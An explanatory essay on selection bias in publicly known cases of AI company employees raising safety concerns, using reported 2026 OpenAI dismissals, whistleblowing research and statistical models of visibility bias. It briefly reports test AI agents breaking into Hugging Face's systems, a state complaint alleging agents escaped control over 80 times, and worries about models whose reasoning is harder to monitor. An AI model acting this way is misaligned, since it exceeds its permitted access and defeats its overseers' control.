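# Selection Bias in Publicly Known Cases of AI Employees Raising Concerns Internally

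## What the public sees of concerns raised inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies sometimes come to believe that a system their employer is building is unsafe, that the company guards its technology badly, or that someone is breaking a law or company rule. A *concern* is such a worry raised inside the company, and an *internal channel* is any route for raising it, such as a manager, a named officer, a compliance team, a hotline or the board. Whether these channels work matters to outsiders because staff may see a danger long before anyone else can. But outsiders hear of few concerns, and mostly of those that led to a dismissal, a resignation, a leak or a lawsuit. Judging the channels by these cases risks *selection bias*, the error of generalizing about a group from members that became visible for reasons related to what is being studied.

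In October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three former safety researchers at ChatGPT maker OpenAI, said the company had fired them on pretexts, for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Other AI employees had already told similar stories. An easy and common inference from these accounts is that the internal channels do not work, because several people say they lost their jobs after raising safety concerns.

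That verdict depends on why each person was dismissed, which the cases don't establish. A dismissal that follows a concern isn't necessarily caused by it. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Korbak as writing that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and that he believed OpenAI fired him for it. OpenAI denies this, and its public statement gave few specifics. If Korbak is right, the firing was *retaliation*, which means harming an employee, through anything from exclusion to dismissal, because they raised a concern. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a dismissal was retaliation. Even Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who argue for stronger legal protection in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say of an earlier disputed dismissal at OpenAI that almost no one can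 prove it was retaliation.

The verdict also needs evidence that the internal channel itself failed. The three OpenAI researchers worried about possible new model designs whose reasoning would be harder for people to follow. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how Balesni posted a link to a proposal against such designs in a chat channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, then helped write a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI investigated the researchers' contact with someone outside the company. A company could listen patiently to its staff and still punish them for talking to outsiders, which would be a real problem but a different one from a failed internal channel.

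Concluding that AI companies handle internal concerns badly also requires a denominator, either the total number of concerns or the number of employees who saw a problem, to compare with the number of failures. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the three researchers' letter, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly before the firings. This suggests that the conclusion may be too harsh. It is only the recollection of three people, but it carries some weight because their grievance gave them reason to say otherwise.

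One proven case can still refute a universal claim, such as the statement by OpenAI's research leaders that the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express printed their note in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. "The channels do not work" is a claim about what usually happens, so a list of cases cannot establish it without data on how many other concerns there were and how they ended.

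### From noticing to publicity

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management researchers Near and Miceli proposed that whistleblowing is a process of four decisions. An observer decides whether an activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity, and then whether to punish the reporter. Their definition includes complaints to anyone inside or outside the organisation who may be able to act, but they noted that most case studies until then had followed people who went outside. The bias toward publicly visible cases therefore long predates the AI industry. For AI companies, two more steps need attention: how the employee raises the concern, and whether the public hears of it.

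It can be hard to notice that there is something to report. Near and Miceli considered illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices and excluded mere suggestions for improvement. Many worries at AI companies fall between the two. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer who releases a model without following its own safety policy may be taking a clear risk without breaking any law. An engineer who sees this may not be sure that there is anything to report.

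Selection also occurs when employees decide whether to speak. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) reports a survey of nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. Those who had observed apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and if they had convincing evidence. If the same holds at AI companies, the concerns that staff keep to themselves will more often be ambiguous than those they report. This is a problem because AI safety concerns are often forecasts about unfinished systems, for which convincing evidence may not yet exist.

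Employees can raise concerns formally or informally. A *formal report* is an entry in the company's reporting system, which logs the concern and obliges someone to follow it up. A talk with a manager or a message to colleagues may leave no such record. The steps Balesni describes taking inside OpenAI were a link in a chat channel, a shared document and some conversations, all of which a count of formal reports could miss.

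A concern is an *addressed concern* if somebody examined it and then acted on it or answered it with reasons, and a *failed concern* if the company ignored it, suppressed it, or punished the person who raised it. Either kind may become a *publicly known case*, meaning that anyone can learn from public sources that it happened and roughly how it went. Near and Miceli add that the cycle can start over. An employee who gets nowhere inside the company may go public, and one who suffers retaliation may file a new complaint about it. The press then often reports mainly on the second complaint, about retaliation such as a firing, and treats the original concern as background.

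Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employees of one company notice something worrying in a year. Forty say nothing because they are unsure or afraid, or assume somebody else has spoken. Of the 60 who speak up, 48 do so informally and 12 file a formal report. The company addresses 40 of the 60 concerns, making a change in 22 cases and explaining why it will not in 18. Of the other 20 employees, 17 never get a proper answer and three are punished for speaking up. One of the 17 resigns with a public statement, and the rest drop the matter or leave quietly. Two of the three who were punished go to the press, and the third accepts a settlement that forbids talking about it. Newspaper readers therefore learn of only three concerns, all of which the company failed to address. The compliance team knows of the 12 formal reports, and nobody knows of all 100 concerns.

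The reader would know of the same three cases if the company had failed to address 55 of the 60 concerns and the other employees it failed had kept quiet. This is *visibility bias*, a form of selection bias in which the way a concern ends affects whether the public hears of it. The hidden cases need not be mostly ones that ended well. In the example, the public misses all 40 addressed concerns, but also 17 of the 20 failures and all 40 employees who never spoke up.

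According to *A Word to the Wise*, by Miceli, Near and Dworkin, ethical managers who learn of possible wrongdoing correct it before it becomes a crisis. Reporters then have no crisis to write about. Policy has also helped keep concerns out of the news. *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011) reports that policymakers in some countries began to favour internal reporting in the 1990s, partly because it let organisations remedy malpractice without a public scandal. On this view, the less the public hears, the better internal reporting is working, but a company that buries complaints would benefit from the same assumption. *The Whistleblower Cases You Never Hear About* (2021), a practitioner's essay from Whistleblower Network News, puts the number of cases the public never reads about at tens of thousands a year. It gives no source for the figure and counts cases that went to outside bodies,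 so it is better evidence of what advisers to whistleblowers experience than of any total.

### What "effective" can mean

Calling a channel effective may mean that people use it, that the company examines what they raise, that it fixes the problems, or that those who speak up come to no harm. Researchers have long distinguished some of these meanings. *Standing Up or Standing By* (2005) lists who blows the whistle, who experiences retaliation and who succeeds in stopping wrongdoing as three separate questions. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, Near (1995) used "effective" only for getting wrongdoing stopped, and complained that there was almost no empirical research on when that happens.

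An internal channel can succeed by one measure and fail by another. A hotline that nobody trusts enough to use will have no record of retaliation, and a company can fix a flaw but get rid of the person who found it. The result of the OpenAI dispute also depends on the measure. The researchers used the routes open to them, and their views reached the top of the company. They may even have prevailed on substance, since a research leader's memo said that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI gave the memo to NPR, the US public broadcaster, whose report KJZZ carried. Whether OpenAI would act on the recommendations was still open, and Wang replied publicly, "Let's see how that pans out". All three researchers had lost their jobs, for reasons on which the two sides disagree. People may therefore agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the internal channel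 failed.

A company can also hear a concern properly and reject it for good reason. Near and Miceli allow that the people in charge may apply different standards from the reporter's, or know something the reporter does not. *The Sound of Silence*, from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, assumes for its purposes that every complaint is warranted. That simplification is fair in a review of why people keep silent, but using it to judge a reporting channel would mean counting every rejection as a failure. The *substantiation rate*, the share of closed reports in which an investigation confirmed the allegation at least in part, does not measure how well a company listens, because a low rate could mean weak allegations or weak investigators.

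Still, a company can easily meet the standard of "answered with reasons", because the reasons can be bad. An outsider who has seen neither the evidence nor the reply cannot judge them.

### How cases become public

A *route to publicity* is the event that makes a case known. There are six main ones.

- The company dismisses an employee, and one side or both explain the dismissal in public.
- An employee resigns and publishes the reasons, as Jacob Coxon did on leaving Anthropic in September 2026; a month later he was testifying to New York City lawmakers, an appearance covered in Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026).
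- Insiders leak to journalists, sometimes years late: UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays a report from five sources about warnings that staff gave OpenAI's management and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.
- Somebody sues, and the court papers describe what employees said.
- An employee complains to a regulator, and the regulator or the employee later discloses it.
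- The company or an outside investigator publishes a report that mentions the concern.

Most of these begin with some breakdown in relations. The last is the most likely to carry good news, and in that case the company often chooses what to tell. Bommasani and colleagues note that most public knowledge of AI developers' practices comes from what the developers deliberately disclose, and that employees disclose things only in exceptional circumstances. The public record therefore includes both what companies chose to release and what came out without their approval.

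Leaks are the hardest of the six to classify, because they can reveal a concern before it is resolved. In November 2026, Axios drew on more than two dozen sources to report that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their newest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that both companies responded that they might slow releases. At the time, those concerns had neither been addressed nor failed, so they don't fit in a tally of outcomes. Open letters are similarly incomplete as evidence about internal channels, since a signature shows that somebody is worried but not whether they told a manager first, or what the manager did.

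Lawsuits occasionally provide a total to compare with the number of publicly known cases. California's case against OpenAI over escaped AI agents is about incidents rather than concerns raised by employees, but it describes a similar gap. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a handful of attacks that had come to light, then alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to give details of the full set of incidents. No court had tested the state's allegations when it filed the complaint.

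### Who relies on the visible cases

Employees deciding whether to raise a concern have the most at stake. In an account carried by Hindustan Times, Korbak told reporters that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns. If those colleagues assume the public cases are typical, some will keep quiet about concerns that the company would have addressed. Believing that speaking up is useless may deter them even more than fear. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents put the chance of achieving something among their two most important motives, compared with about 40% for protection from retaliation. The opposite misreading is also dangerous, because an employee who takes no precautions on the grounds that most concerns probably end well may have a manager who retaliates.

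Legislators also work from the visible cases. After the October firings, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). A federal bill that would protect AI staff and contractors from retaliation was still pending in early November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Even one employee punished without a remedy is a reason to pass such a law, whatever the failure rate, but the law's design does depend on how often each kind of failure happens. In the invented company above, protection from retaliation would help the three employees who suffered it and might encourage some of the 40 who kept silent to speak up, but it would do little for the 17 who never got an answer. If legislators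 instead assumed the problem was small because few cases are public, and did nothing, they would help none of these employees.

Groups that rate AI companies on safety can be misled by the number of public cases. A company with many may have bad channels for raising concerns, but it may also have more staff, more press attention, or employees who feel free to talk, and a company with none may have better lawyers. Sayidali and colleagues recount how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. His case is publicly known because he refused, so a rating that marks companies down for each known case would have given OpenAI a better score if he had signed.

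Companies defend themselves by pointing to cases the public doesn't see. OpenAI's research leaders wrote, in the note that Financial Express printed, that safety debates "happen every day at OpenAI". That may well be true, but it doesn't show how often those debates change anything or what happens to the employees who speak up most. Executives can also misjudge their own company by relying on the concerns that reach them. A board that took the 12 formal reports in the example to be all the concerns would miss another 48 that employees had raised and 40 that they had kept to themselves.

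## How publicity distorts the apparent failure rate

Someone who read about every publicly known case could work out the *public share* of failures, meaning failed concerns as a percentage of all the cases that became public. Because of visibility bias, this share can be far from the true failure rate, and a short formula gives the size of the error. It uses odds instead of percentages. The odds of failure are the number of failed concerns divided by the number of addressed ones, so a failure rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The formula is:

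> odds of failure among public cases = true odds of failure × (chance that a failed concern becomes public ÷ chance that an addressed concern becomes public)

The part in brackets is the *publicity ratio*. To derive the formula, suppose employees raise N concerns and a fraction p of them fail. If a failed concern becomes public with probability a, and an addressed one with probability b, the public can expect to see N × p × a failures and N × (1 − p) × b addressed concerns. Dividing the first by the second gives p/(1 − p) × a/b. N cancels out, so the expected mix of public cases would be the same at a company with 200 concerns a year as at one with 2,000. The formula leaves out unresolved concerns, and a and b are averages, which can hide a lot of variation.

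Statisticians use the same relation when they choose a sample by outcome. A medical researcher might recruit every patient with a rare disease but only a few healthy people, because a random sample would contain almost no patients. SAS, which makes statistical software, describes a correction for such samples that adds the logarithm of a ratio to the model. The ratio is the odds of the outcome in the sample divided by the odds in the population. For concerns at AI companies, it would be the publicity ratio. The researcher can make the correction because she knows how she recruited people. Outsiders can only guess at the publicity ratio, since nobody designed the process by which concerns become news.

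### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees of one company raise 200 concerns, of which 20 fail and 180 are addressed. A failed concern has a 30% chance of becoming public and an addressed one a 0.5% chance, so the publicity ratio is 60. On average, the public would see 6 of the failures and 0.9 of the addressed concerns. About 87% of the public cases would then be failures, although the true failure rate is 10%. The formula gives the same answer, since multiplying the true odds of failure, 1 to 9, by 60 gives about 6.7 to 1, or 87%.

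If the company were much worse and half of all concerns failed, the public could expect to hear of 30 failures and 0.5 addressed concerns, so failures would make up 98% of public cases. The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates, keeping the 200 concerns and the two chances of publicity fixed.

| True failure rate | Expected public failures | Expected public addressed concerns | Expected public cases | Public share of failures |
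|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 76% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 87% |
| 25% | 15.0 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 95% |
| 50% | 30.0 | 0.5 | 30.5 | 98% |

When the true failure rate rises from 10% to 50%, the share of public cases that are failures rises by only 11 percentage points. In practice, this share would be even less informative because so few addressed concerns become public. If concerns become public independently of one another, the company with the 10% failure rate has a 41% chance that none of its 180 addressed concerns becomes public, so that every public case is a failure. At the company where half of all concerns fail, the chance is 61%. A reader who finds only failures therefore learns little about which company it is.

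The number of public cases is much more sensitive. It rises from 6.9 to 30.5, and chance would rarely hide the difference, because the better company's count would fall between about 3 and 11 in roughly 19 years out of 20. Someone who knew that there had been 200 concerns and knew both probabilities of publicity could tell the companies apart from the count alone.

Without that knowledge, the number of public cases is ambiguous too. A small company with about 45 concerns, half of which failed, would also produce about 6.9 public cases. So would a company with 200 concerns and 100 failures if each failure had only a 6.4% chance of becoming public. Seven public cases could come from a company that handles 90% of concerns properly or one that handles only half properly.

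### Working backwards from the public record

To estimate the true failure rate from the public record, outsiders need to reverse the formula and divide the public odds of failure by the publicity ratio. If 87% of public cases are failures, the true failure rate is 40% with a ratio of 10, 10% with a ratio of 60, and about 3% with a ratio of 200. The true rate would be 87% only if failed and addressed concerns were equally likely to become public.

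Much of the disagreement about internal channels at AI companies could therefore be about the publicity ratio. Two people can accept every reported case and still disagree widely about how often these channels fail, because one thinks addressed concerns almost never make the news and the other thinks they sometimes do. More reported cases of the same kind won't settle this. They would need to know how often addressed concerns become public, and people outside the companies have little evidence about that.

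The publicity ratio probably also differs between companies. In the invented company described earlier, two of the three employees who were punished went to the press, but only one of the 17 who never got a proper answer did. An employer that fires its critics will therefore tend to have a higher ratio than one that ignores them, even if the same fraction of concerns fails at both. Because no addressed concern at the invented company became public, all of its public cases were failures, as they would have been at any true failure rate above zero.

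If the ratio at a company stays constant over time, the public odds move in proportion to the true odds. With enough cases, an outsider could then see that things were getting worse without knowing how bad they were to begin with. But a handful of cases a year is too few for this, and the ratio is unlikely to stay constant while press interest in AI companies is changing quickly.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

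People make the same error when they look for causes. Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, criticised political scientists for selecting cases "on the dependent variable", meaning by the outcome they want to explain. If countries A and B grew quickly and a researcher studies only those two, she can find out what they have in common but not whether the slow-growing countries C to G have it too, which she also needs to know to explain the growth.

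Geddes's main example is the theory that repressing labour helps a developing country grow. Scholars had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all had fast growth and tightly controlled unions, and concluded that the control contributed to the growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. In the wider sample, repression explained about 7% of the variation in growth, and the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes didn't claim to have refuted the theory, since comparing two variables leaves out too much, but the apparent evidence for it disappeared in the wider sample.

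A reader of the AI cases can make the same mistake. Even if most employees who lost their jobs after raising a concern had first taken it to senior people, that would not show that going over a manager's head gets people fired. Most employees with a serious concern may take it to senior people, and nearly all of them may keep their jobs. Checking this requires cases where a concern reached senior people and ended well, which are missing from the public record.

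Geddes applies such a check to a theory about revolutions. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from France, Russia and China, that military threats from abroad help cause revolutions. Geddes took Latin American countries that had the social structure Skocpol's theory requires, and looked for lost wars that had led to an invasion or a loss of territory. Seven such defeats were not followed by a revolution within 20 years, and one was. Two revolutions happened without any such defeat. Geddes admits that the sample wasn't random and the measure of threat was crude, but the test starts from the supposed cause and traces what followed. For AI companies, an equivalent test would start with a set of concerns soon after employees raise them and track how each one ends.

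Selection by outcome can also happen without anyone intending it. Some scholars had looked only at East Asia, where labour repression did seem to go with growth. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year in that period, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing countries from that region came close to choosing them for fast growth. Collecting AI cases from press archives, whistleblowers' lawyers or former employees has a similar effect, because employees whose concerns went well have less reason to talk to a journalist, hire a lawyer or leave. Collections of known whistleblowers have the same weakness. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) acknowledges it in its own sample, citing Geddes.

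A study's end date can also bias it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that Chile was learning to control inflation, using figures that ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of lasting control. An assessment of OpenAI's internal channels that ends with the firings of October 2026 has a similar problem, because the firings are why many people are looking. An assessment that ended after a quiet year would be at least as prone to bias.

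### Comparing public cases with one another

Selection can distort comparisons among the public cases as well as the overall failure rate. For example, it can mislead a reader about whether companies treat famous researchers better than unknown engineers. This happens when both variables being compared affect who gets into the sample. *Collider Scope*, an article on selection bias in health research, observes that people often expect a selected sample to give a wrong figure for how common something is, but to leave the relationships between variables roughly intact.

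Statisticians call such a sample *conditioned on a common effect*, or on a *collider*. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a prestigious school that selects pupils for academic or sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the general population but strongly related among the school's pupils, because a pupil who is bad at sport probably got in for academic ability.

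Their main example comes from early in the pandemic, when Britain had few Covid tests. In their simplified version, only frontline health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care could get one. Many of the tested health workers had mild cases, while everyone else tested was seriously ill. Anyone who looked only at tested people would have concluded that working in health care protects against severe Covid, even if the truth was the opposite. The distortion can also change with the sample. Griffith and colleagues describe data from a symptom-tracking app in which people who took a common type of blood-pressure drug were about twice as likely to report Covid. In an earlier, smaller version of the same data, the odds ratio was above four, and among users who had been tested, the drug looked mildly protective.

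Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company receives 100 concerns from well-known researchers and 100 from unknown engineers, and fails to address 10 in each group. Journalists follow the well-known researchers closely, so 50% of their failed concerns become public, as do 4% of their addressed ones. For the engineers, the figures are 10% and 0.1%. On average, the public then hears of 5 failures and 3.6 addressed concerns from the researchers, a failure share of 58%, and of 1 failure and 0.09 addressed concerns from the engineers, a share of 92%. The company appears to treat the researchers much better, even though it fails both groups at the same 10% rate.

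The gap follows from the odds formula. The publicity ratio is 12.5 for the researchers and 100 for the engineers, so the public odds of failure differ by a factor of eight even though the true odds are equal. If the ratio had been 100 in both groups, the public share would have been 92% in both. That would badly overestimate the failure rate, but the comparison between the groups would be right. Griffith and colleagues give the general rule that two causes of selection stay unrelated in the sample if their effects on the chance of selection multiply exactly, and that otherwise the bias can go in either direction. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) covers variables that take only two values, such as famous or not and failed or addressed.

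So even a modest finding from the public cases, such as that one group of employees fares worse than another, needs an argument that publicity works the same way for both groups. This is easy to forget. Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, warn social scientists that this kind of bias is a central problem for causal inference and can be hard to recognise in practice.

### Disputes that reach a court

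Lawyers have studied a similar problem for four decades. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes, because the parties choose which ones to settle. This matters for AI companies because lawsuits are one way concerns become public.

In their model, each dispute is placed on a line by how far the defendant's behaviour departed from what the law requires. The plaintiff would win on one side of a fixed point and the defendant on the other. Neither party knows the dispute's exact position, so each estimates it with some random error. They go to trial only if the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no settlement would suit both. More precisely, the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning must exceed the extra cost of a trial over a settlement,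 divided by the amount at stake.

Large gaps between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning arise mostly in close cases. Klerman and Lee illustrate this in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). If the plaintiff's estimate of the facts falls exactly on the legal standard, she puts her chance of winning at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts it at 16%, and the 34-point gap makes a trial likely. But if the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the standard, she puts her chance at 2.2%, and a defendant one standard deviation further down puts it at 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but their predictions differ by only about two points. Priest and Klein concluded that clear cases settle and close ones go to trial, so plaintiffs tend to win about half of all trials, regardless of the legal standard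 or the overall strength of disputes.

The 50% prediction assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake, that their errors are unbiased, and that they settle whenever a settlement would benefit both. It holds exactly only in the limit, as the errors shrink towards zero. Priest and Klein thought that real courts were close to this limit because only about 1% of American cases went to trial, and they assumed that the other 99% settled. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial, and later research put the settlement rate at around two-thirds.

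The main criticism of Priest and Klein's model is that it assumes both sides estimate the outcome equally well, when one party often knows more. Defendants who know they are in the wrong are keen to accept a settlement offer, while those who know they did nothing wrong refuse, so the defendants who go to trial are disproportionately innocent. The economist Steven Shavell proved that with this kind of unequal information, plaintiffs could win any percentage of trials. Klerman and Lee consider the 50% prediction poorly supported, but they regard the basic point that trials are not a random sample as well established in theory and mostly confirmed by evidence.

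Selection can bias the picture in either direction. Experts who reviewed American medical malpractice claims found that 10% of the claims involving a real medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of the claims without one, so trials gave too favourable a picture of the doctors. Thirteenth-century English records show the opposite bias. For a time, judges there took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled, and juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases but only 37% in the settled ones. A study of New York City cases found almost no difference in value between settlements and trial awards.

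A dispute between an AI company and a former employee probably resembles the malpractice claims more than the medieval prosecutions. The company usually knows better than the employee why it dismissed them, and it has money and a reputation to protect. If the resemblance holds, the company will tend to settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. A run of court victories for AI companies would then be weak evidence that their former employees' complaints were unfounded. This is inferred from other kinds of dispute, and AI companies may behave differently, for instance by fighting a weak case to discourage others.

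Priest and Klein's stronger claim, that nobody can learn anything about the law or the quality of disputes from the percentage of trials that plaintiffs win, has not held up well. Employees bring weaker discrimination cases in recessions, when it is harder to find another job, and one study found that plaintiffs' win rate at trial fell in recessions. Selection had weakened the signal without removing it. In the invented figures for AI concerns, the public share also rises with the true failure rate, but too little to be of much use when there are only a few cases.

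### What keeps failures hidden

At the company with a 10% failure rate, the public misses 14 of the 20 failures, yet it still overestimates how common failures are among concerns. The public record can therefore make AI companies look worse than they are while concealing most of their failures, because the first effect concerns the share of concerns that end in failure and the second concerns the number of failures.

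Settlements remove some of the most serious failures from view. An employee who suffered clear retaliation has a good story for a journalist but also a strong legal claim, so the company has a reason to pay for silence. A non-disparagement agreement, like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI, can keep an employee quiet even when there is no dispute. Employees who want another job in a small industry may stay silent even if they have signed nothing.

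An employee may stay silent out of fear, or because their manager ignored the concern and they expect that going public would change nothing either. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40% to 80% of their cases, all of which involved people who eventually spoke up. People who stayed silent probably felt at least as much of both, but a sample of whistleblowers can't show this.

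Suppose that these pressures reduce the chance that a failed concern becomes public from 30% to 6.4%, while the chance for addressed concerns stays at 0.5%. At the company where 20 of 200 concerns fail, about two cases would then become public on average instead of seven, and failures' share of public cases would drop from 87% to 59%. That share would be closer to the true rate of 10% only because the company had become better at hiding its failures.

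If a company's ordinary confidentiality rules made every concern half as likely to become public, however it ended, the number of public cases would fall by half but the share that were failures would stay the same. If the company instead published accounts of half of its 180 addressed concerns and said nothing about the failures, the public would see 90 successes and about 6 failures. The apparent failure rate would be about 6%, which is lower than the true rate. Visibility bias therefore doesn't always make companies look worse, and a company can reverse it by publishing its own examples, without changing how it handles concerns.

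These figures exclude employees who never raised their concerns. If another 100 people at the company noticed a problem and told nobody, the failure rate among the 200 concerns raised would still be 10%, but the internal channel would not have helped 120 of the 300 people who saw a problem, or 40%. Whether the 100 employees' silence counts as a failure of the channel depends on why they kept silent, which outsiders can learn only by asking them.

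### What the visible cases can establish

Cases selected for their outcome can still prove that the outcome occurred. If documents or a court finding show that a company punished an employee for raising a concern, that remains true however many other concerns were handled well. But a dismissal alone, like those of the three OpenAI researchers, does not prove retaliation.

Confirmed cases also establish a minimum number of failures. If outsiders can confirm six separate failures, there were at least six, whatever the publicity ratio was. For this minimum to be accurate, they have to count an episode only once if it appears in both a leak and a later lawsuit, and leave out cases whose cause is still in dispute. Calculating a minimum failure rate also requires the total number of concerns raised. Six confirmed failures among 200 concerns, for example, mean a failure rate of at least 3%. Statisticians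 can use methods such as bounds and capture–recapture to learn more from partial information.

The public cases are most valuable for showing how failures happen. Geddes, whose paper criticizes selecting cases by outcome, still calls such studies ideal for working out in detail how something comes about and a good source of new hypotheses, though they can't test those hypotheses. Aviation safety relies on similar material. NASA collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other staff. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says the agency doesn't verify the reports, but describes their narratives as an exceptionally rich source for policy, research and training. A report of a confusing instruction can be enough to get the instruction rewritten, even though it doesn't show how many pilots misread it.

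A detailed account of one failed concern can reveal faults that a company can fix without knowing how common they are. For example, the employee may have told a manager who had no duty to pass the concern on, or the investigator may have worked for the person it was about. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, discusses why even researchers who do not want to generalise should worry about how their cases were chosen. That worry applies here because employees who are punished are more likely to become known than those who never get an answer, so we can probably learn more from the public cases about retaliation than about neglect.

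## AI cases by the way they became public

How a case became public affects what outsiders can learn from it. After a dismissal, they usually hear two versions of why the relationship broke down. An employee who resigns may not mention in their statement whether they raised the matter inside the company.

### Dismissals

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026, had raised at least two concerns inside the company, one about future models whose reasoning people could no longer follow and one about outside scrutiny. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, look into the incident. Korbak told reporters that he had warned internally that METR would not get enough access, according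 to Hindustan Times, which doesn't say whom he warned. OpenAI's vice president for research and safety wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

The dismissals grew out of a leak investigation. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI's security staff were questioning the three researchers and some of their colleagues. The staff suspected that the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its inquiry. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings that began at the same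 hour. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

By their own accounts, the three heard different reasons, and none got details in writing. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says he was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports her explanation that she had needed the access for recruiting and had later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She also says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

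OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, and that Signal was not an approved tool, though its use was not the only reason for the firings. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR. But it told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that some of it involved that work.

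OpenAI praised the researchers' willingness to speak up in a statement that Financial Express printed. It may still have punished them for their views, or it may have found serious breaches that it won't describe, or reached a wrong conclusion in a hurried leak investigation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as writing that part of him wishes it had been only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

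Some of this could be checked. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep AI reasoning visible, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI must know whether that is true, and it knows what happened to the other employees it questioned. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Retaliation would look more likely if colleagues who used them with outsiders, but had raised no concerns, kept their jobs, and less likely if they were also dismissed.

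In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists METR among them. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. All three called the terms a retreat from the September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give assessors the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noting that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat and may talk only to certain people. He also quotes Balesni, who said that in his last week at OpenAI he asked colleagues why the company was still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. The researchers were too pessimistic about METR but had a point about access, though this doesn't show why they lost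 their jobs.

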